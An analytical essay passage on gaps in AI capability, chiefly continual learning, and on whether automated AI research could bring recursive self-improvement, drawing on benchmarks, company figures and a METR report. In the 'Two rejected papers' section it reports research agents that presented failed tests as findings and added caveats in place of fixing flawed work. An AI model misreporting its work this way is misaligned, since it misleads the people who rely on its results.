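*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls this kind of penalty regularization and lists two other remedies. *Replay* mixes old examples in with the new ones. *Architecture-based* methods give new tasks their own weights. LoRA, a popular architecture-based technique, freezes the original network and trains a small add-on. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical add-on has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the grid's 16.8 million. According to Transformer, LoRA handles small updates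 well but can't teach a model a large new skill.

Google researchers have tried changing the network's design. Their Titans system runs a frozen main model beside a small memory module that adjusts its own weights whenever the input is unexpected. Their later method, Nested Learning, changes some weights quickly and others slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard networks on several benchmarks, but it has at most 1.3 billion weights, and the researchers didn't test whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that HOPE probably just forgets a little less. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls forgetting "totally curable", though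 he has founded a company to build agents that learn continually.

Companies also have reasons to keep weights fixed. Users could teach a model to behave badly, and earlier safety tests might no longer apply once it had changed.

Most deployed systems therefore store lessons as text. The simplest method keeps the whole history in the *context window*, the text a model can consider at once. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) compares this with two other methods, a notepad that the model updates as it works and a "playbook" of lessons that the system revises after each job. Other systems keep a database and search it for relevant entries. Simply Thought's *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work much like learning on the job, even if nobody works out how to update the weights.

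Storage space may not be the main obstacle. Patel estimates elsewhere that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, an employee takes in two million words in six months of work, somewhat more than the largest context windows of one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words) can hold. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* considers windows of ten billion tokens, which would hold everything an employee hears and reads in nearly 2,000 years of work. An agent would fill any window much sooner, since it also stores the files it opens and its own reasoning. But even an agent with unlimited space has to find the relevant lesson and apply it without a reminder.

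### What the tests found

The most direct evidence comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which more than 50 professionals helped to write. It has 120 five-level tasks from 89 occupational roles. An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system passed 47.7% of all levels and finished all five levels in 23.3% of tasks.

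Those last two figures reveal less about learning than they seem to. Suppose an agent learns nothing and has the same chance $p$ of passing every level it reaches. Finishing 23.3% of tasks requires $p^5 = 0.233$, so $p \approx 0.75$, and the agent would pass

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5} \approx 45\%$$

of the levels, close to the measured 47.7%. If the later levels are harder, the best system may have learned just enough to keep up. The gain from feedback is easier to interpret, and it is small. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for better memory systems, likewise describes deployed agents as repeating the same errors and struggling with outdated information.

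Earlier reports of success with stored notes warrant some caution. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), studies in which agents drew lessons from their own past attempts mostly scored a single try at each task. None measured how reliably the agent succeeded over repeated tries, which matters more to an employer.

Updating weights already works in narrow settings. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones, and Bosch could not practically store all its sensor data for retraining. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. But these models only predict maintenance needs, so continual learning, like chess, evidently has narrow solutions that don't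 produce other capabilities.

Experiments with language models have shown smaller gains. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November study in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. Its best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Five of the eight sessions in that round ended with no edit, and three smaller models either made none or damaged themselves. Continual learning would require gains to accumulate, but each session started again from the original weights.

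Some researchers at the AI companies had expected faster progress. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The October exam results make that look unlikely.

### Other lists

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities and scores each out of 10. The abilities come from a theory that psychologists built through factor analysis of human test scores. The definition leaves out physical skills, and the paper doesn't claim to predict which jobs AI can automate.

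| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storing memories includes applying someone's preferences and corrections "consistently and unprompted over time", which is what Patel wanted from an AI editor. Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately so that a system can't use one ability to make up for lacking another. Their test is therefore stricter than Lambert's view requires, because he would accept a system that gets the same results by reading its notes.

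Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, and Laura Hiscott used the same framework in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of the remaining gaps and singled out continual learning as the one that might need a breakthrough.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that the capability language models lack is a *world model*, a system that predicts how a situation will change if someone takes a particular action. A machine with a good one could imagine several sequences of actions, compare the predicted results with its goal and carry out the best sequence. LeCun's designs predict a compressed description of a scene rather than every pixel of a future video frame, because details such as how each leaf will move are unpredictable. In June 2025 Meta reported that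 one such model, V-JEPA 2, had learned from over a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65 to 80% of the time. This is promising evidence about simple movements, but it doesn't show that world models would help with tasks such as preparing a tax return.

LeCun's full list has four items: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning, and planning. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, has six: planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization, and reliability. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

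Patel added data efficiency to his own list in June 2026. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, estimates that a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, or 50,000 to a million times as many. LeCun counts visual data as well, and by his estimate a child receives more data than a model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at some 20 megabytes a second the eyes have sent the brain about $10^{15}$ bytes. He estimated that this was roughly 50 times the text used to train a large language model in early 2024. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, so neither figure is a fair measure of useful experience. Each supports the remedy its proponent already favours, since Patel wants better learners and LeCun wants models that learn from video.

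All of these lists except Sutskever's single item include some form of memory or learning from experience. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the lists were independent, because Patel interviewed several of the people who make such lists and later writers cite him. The lists also differ on what is still missing. LeCun lists reasoning, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 seven points out of ten for it.

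### Items that have come off the lists

Patel writes that people once thought general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning would be enough for AGI. Models now have all three to a large degree, yet they don't meet his definition of AGI, which is being able to do 95% of knowledge-work jobs without people. He expects the same to happen with continual learning, the missing ability he emphasizes. He predicts that by 2030 companies will have made major progress on it and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but he will be saying that "we also need X, Y, and Z".

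The scores Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 show the same process. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, and two years later GPT-5 scored zero on one. Reasoning, vision and hearing accounted for 17 of the 30 points gained, while the score for storing memories did not change. A forecaster who called reasoning the missing capability in 2023 would have been right that it was missing and that developers would soon supply much of it, but wrong to expect the other gaps to close with it.

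Lists of missing capabilities can grow as well as shrink. Patel's list grew between 2025 and 2026, and ARC Prize's games tested exploration and working out a goal, which its earlier puzzles had not. So defenders of a short list can't assume that it will eventually run out just because it has been getting shorter.

### Tasks that lack several things

Even if continual learning holds back most tasks, supplying it would complete only the tasks that lack nothing else. Suppose models lack five capabilities and each task needs each of them with probability one half, independently. Every capability on the list then holds back half of all tasks. After developers have supplied $n$ of the five, the share of tasks that models can do is

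$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{5-n}.$$

| Capabilities supplied | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that models can do | 3% | 6% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

The first capability makes 3% of tasks newly possible and the last makes 50% newly possible, though equally many tasks need each one. Patel's original forecast of a huge jump would therefore be right if continual learning came last. Evidence that many jobs need continual learning can't show that it comes last, because just as many would need it if it came first.

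Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected in his reply to the 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that something other than learning on the job held models back on most useful tasks. In software, for example, they could not yet match what a person does in three hours, and they usually failed because they were poor agents or got confused. METR's software tests show that this obstacle has since shrunk a great deal.

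Progress of this kind can make a different gap, the inability to learn on the job, matter for the first time. A worker who forgets everything overnight does nearly as well as one who doesn't on a three-hour task, which leaves little time to learn, but does much worse on a three-month project. METR's measure also understates this gap, because the people METR times are new to each project and work far more slowly than maintainers who have learned on the job.

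Continual learning may depend on other missing capabilities. If a video made by an AI editor attracted few viewers, the editor would have to work out whether the title, the guest or the pacing was to blame, even if it could store every lesson perfectly. A wrong diagnosis would make its next video worse. Greenblatt says AIs are weak at judging their own work and at learning much from a single experience, though he thinks both are matters of degree and already improving. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., 2026) similarly argues that researchers have concentrated on managing context and preventing forgetting, when the aim is for a model to become more competent as the world changes.

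Continual learning is also several requirements under one name. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets out three for an agent that learns by trial and error:

- Nobody tells the agent which task it is doing or when the task has changed.
- The agent works through one uninterrupted life, and nobody resets the world to undo its mistakes.
- It keeps learning the whole time.

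None of these capabilities implies the others. For example, an agent that updated itself every minute would still be a poor employee if someone had to announce each new task to it.

Even before anyone solves continual learning, researchers can look for hidden gaps by supplying the missing capability by hand. They could take the notes, corrections and examples that an experienced editor has built up over six months and give them to both a model and a competent editor who is new to the show. If the newcomer did well and the model did badly, the model would lack something besides memory. Arpit Sharma's experiment with the Winograd schemas worked this way, and his program did well once people supplied the knowledge by hand. The test would be less informative about skills like playing the saxophone, because the newcomer would fail too.

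## Automated AI research

Reliability and continual learning would help with the remaining tasks directly, since an accountant or an editor needs both. Automated AI research would help indirectly. A system that could do only AI research couldn't do accounting, but people could use it to build a system that can. This is the production claim, and it doesn't require AI research to share any ability with the remaining tasks. Unlike the claims about chess, it also includes the possibility that automated researchers could first build better automated researchers.

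### From Good to AI 2027

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). He argued that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

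I. J. Good's argument begins with a machine that already surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because the present-day version begins with a machine skilled only at AI research, it needs further assumptions about how the machine's remaining gaps would be closed.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives the best-known sequence of milestones. In it, an automated coder arrives in March 2027, and a system better than people at everything follows around the end of that year.

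| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| An automated coder writes research software better and faster than the best engineers, in many copies | Skill at programming tasks that a computer can check carries over to the messy software of an AI company |
| Research speeds up | Writing code is a large part of what slows research down |
| An automated researcher also chooses the experiments and interprets them | Developers can train research judgement, or it grows out of the other skills |
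| Each generation of researchers builds a better one | Improvements don't get harder to find faster than the researchers improve, and there is enough computing power |
| The resulting system does the rest | The remaining tasks are waiting for better algorithms, and not for something that research can't supply |

People call the cycle in the fourth row *recursive self-improvement*, though they disagree on how much automation the term requires. The *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, defines it as AI systems doing the whole job with no human intervention. No company claims to have reached that point.

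### What the companies measure

Anthropic measures its progress on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it does the whole task without a person. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found from internal records such as Slack messages that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

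Anthropic rated itself, and at AL4 a person still decides what to do and checks the result. But generous ratings alone can't easily explain a rise from 1% to 26% in six months, unless they became more generous over that period.

Anthropic's figures for code are more dramatic but less informative, because nobody thinks its research sped up as much as its code output. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

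In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output.

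Agents now finish far more tasks without help than they did in the spring. OpenAI estimates that in March they finished 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The October rates given earlier were twice as high for the shorter tasks and 2.7 times as high for the longer ones. The company's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher. According to Fortune (2026), it would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

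### Two rejected papers

These figures cover work that researchers chose to hand over. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could do a whole project. They gave it the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so it couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data given to a model for tables has changed. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work in the role of conference reviewers.

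The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. "The experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand," one wrote.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors.

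The agents' judgement was much worse. They dropped good hypotheses after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. In the personas project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. They repeatedly asked AI reviewers for criticism, and when the reviews were bad, they added caveats to the paper instead of changing the research.

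Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Developers have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test on newer models.

They also point out that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of AI development needs open-ended research. Much of it may be a search for changes that raise a known score, and agents have already beaten human experts at this kind of search in several published tests. If so, an agent that can't write a decent conference paper could still speed up the development of the next model.

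### Whether the loop sustains itself

Good's "unquestionably" doesn't follow even if machines do all the research, because discoveries can get harder to make. In farming and in chip-making, steady progress has taken ever more researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore ask when progress would keep speeding up with the number of people and the amount of computing power held fixed. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model it happens if

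$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model of given ability takes less computing power to train. The ratio $g_A/g_R$ is the return to research. The term $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms.

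Cunningham and colleagues put the first factor at about 1, since efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability in points on Epoch's index and estimate the last factor at 6.5, which means that gaining a point takes roughly $1/6.5$, or 15%, more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, a productivity gain of about 15% a point, with what Anthropic's staff reported. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, and the release of Opus 4.8. Staff said Claude had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% a point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$). Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain ($1.15^{16} \approx 9$). Cunningham and colleagues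 think even the fourfold figure is too high, and engineers' work is only part of what research takes. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

That conclusion is sensitive to the first factor. One estimate they list, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research would be $\ln 10/\ln 3 \approx 2.1$ and the threshold about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But effort may also be growing much faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which would raise the threshold again. The companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and agents.

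### The pace at Anthropic

Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in August 2026 that it had not reached this point, and it gave METR 11 weeks of access to check.

METR's November report found that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. A few days before the report came out, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

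Those two statements are consistent. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI would then be multiplying the pace by $2/1.2 \approx 1.7$, a little less than two.

Readers outside the company have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and that it was published shortly before the company's planned share sale. Some sceptics think Anthropic's progress comes from spending on computing power, which has grown even faster. METR rejected that explanation, but much of its reasoning is redacted.

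Even if METR is right, a doubled pace doesn't establish a self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's test scores over time follow a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025. If the line stays straight from here, AI gave research a large one-time speedup. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the line would keep getting steeper with no increase in staff or computing power, and a single bend isn't enough evidence of that. Naam estimates that agents inside OpenAI and Google are reliable only on tasks that take some minutes, which also suggests a limited speedup. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the published experiments and finds that systems can keep useful changes to themselves and sometimes get better at making them, but that no study has established a reliable acceleration.

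### The parts of research that stay slow

Suppose half the time in a research project goes to programming and half to deciding what the results mean. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long as before. Even if programming took no time, the project would still take 50% as long. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck once Claude wrote most of the code.

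Cunningham and colleagues expect that if AI is good at improving one part of a training system and bad at another, algorithmic progress will come in a "growth spurt" that ends when the other part accounts for most of the cost. Work by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that the slow part of research might be judging which results deserve more effort.

Defenders can reply that the bottlenecks change as agents improve. Two years ago agents were bad at most research engineering, and the share of tasks they finish alone is rising. Training might also improve their judgement if something could grade it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, and it found many of the faults the human experts found. A dependable reviewer could grade millions of practice projects. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether this reviewer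 recognises good research or rejects everything.

The production claim also does not require endless acceleration. A year of acceleration might be enough to produce, for example, a method for continual learning.

### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, which require chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A thousand automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but the results are inconclusive.

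There is also evidence that better algorithms pay off mainly in larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress was worth a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and 1.5 at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $T$ is the computing power used in training. With $T$ fixed at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further adds nothing. Automated researchers in such a world would run out of useful discoveries until somebody built more data centres.

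One reply is that companies found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would look for other kinds of improvement, and nobody knows how many there are. Another reply is that better AI earns money, which buys more chips. This is slower than improving software, and local opposition can block the data centres needed. Opponents stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

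A survey of OpenAI's researchers gives some indirect evidence on whether experiments are the only bottleneck in their work. OpenAI asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. That would be a very bad trade if experiments were the only thing holding them back. However, the researchers were guessing, and about a short period in which a team can rely on experiments it has already run.

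### Data from outside the data centre

An automated researcher can invent and test a learning algorithm inside a data centre, but it can't find out there how a worn gripper slips on a wet plate or why one firm's customers cancel their orders. Robots and on-the-job learning both seem to lack this kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which does useful work in the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so it can accelerate while broad capability hardly changes. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in both. AI would then improve much faster at programming and mathematics than at other tasks, making its abilities more uneven.

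The best reply to the objection that data limits automated AI research is that better algorithms need less data. People learn from far fewer words than language models do, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns quickly from few examples and keeps learning after deployment, which could turn narrow progress into broad progress. Researchers disagree on whether past progress supports this. Some estimate that most new algorithms let models get more out of the same data, while Beren Millidge argues that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data.

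Faster research brings the closing dates of the last gaps nearer together when the gaps need only better algorithms, but it helps less when a gap also needs data from the physical world. If two gaps need only better algorithms and would close four years apart at the old pace of research, they would close two years apart at double the pace and less than five months apart at ten times the pace, even though the two tasks have nothing in common. A gap that needs four years of work on algorithms followed by three years of collecting data from the physical world would take seven years to close at the old pace, five at double the pace and 3.4 at ten times the pace, and no amount of automated research would bring it below three.

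### Broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that automating ordinary work across the economy would matter more than automating research. One of their reasons is that deliberate research and development accounts for a smaller share of economic growth than people tend to think, so most of the value of AI would come from doing the enormous amount of other work.

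That may be true but have little bearing on how fast AI improves, since an AI company mainly wants better models from its researchers. Automating research and automating ordinary work also support each other. Systems that do ordinary work bring in revenue and data, which companies can use to build the next model.

Erdil and Barnett's other point is more damaging to the production claim. A researcher's whole job takes a wide range of abilities, such as running projects for months, working with colleagues and deciding what matters. A system with all of them could probably do most other office jobs too. Automated research would then arrive near the end of automation, with few gaps left for it to close. This is a requirement claim about AI research, and like the earlier ones it may overlook a narrow solution. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and much of it can be scored, which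 is why agents have got further with it than with housework. The two rejected papers support Erdil and Barnett's view, because the agents lacked judgement.

An AI company can speed up its research without automating the whole job, though. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic has nearly doubled its pace with systems that still need supervision. At that pace the remaining gaps would close sooner, but many would still close years apart. For all of them to close within months, research would have to go perhaps ten times faster. That would require removing people from nearly every part of it, including the parts that Erdil and Barnett expect machines to master last.
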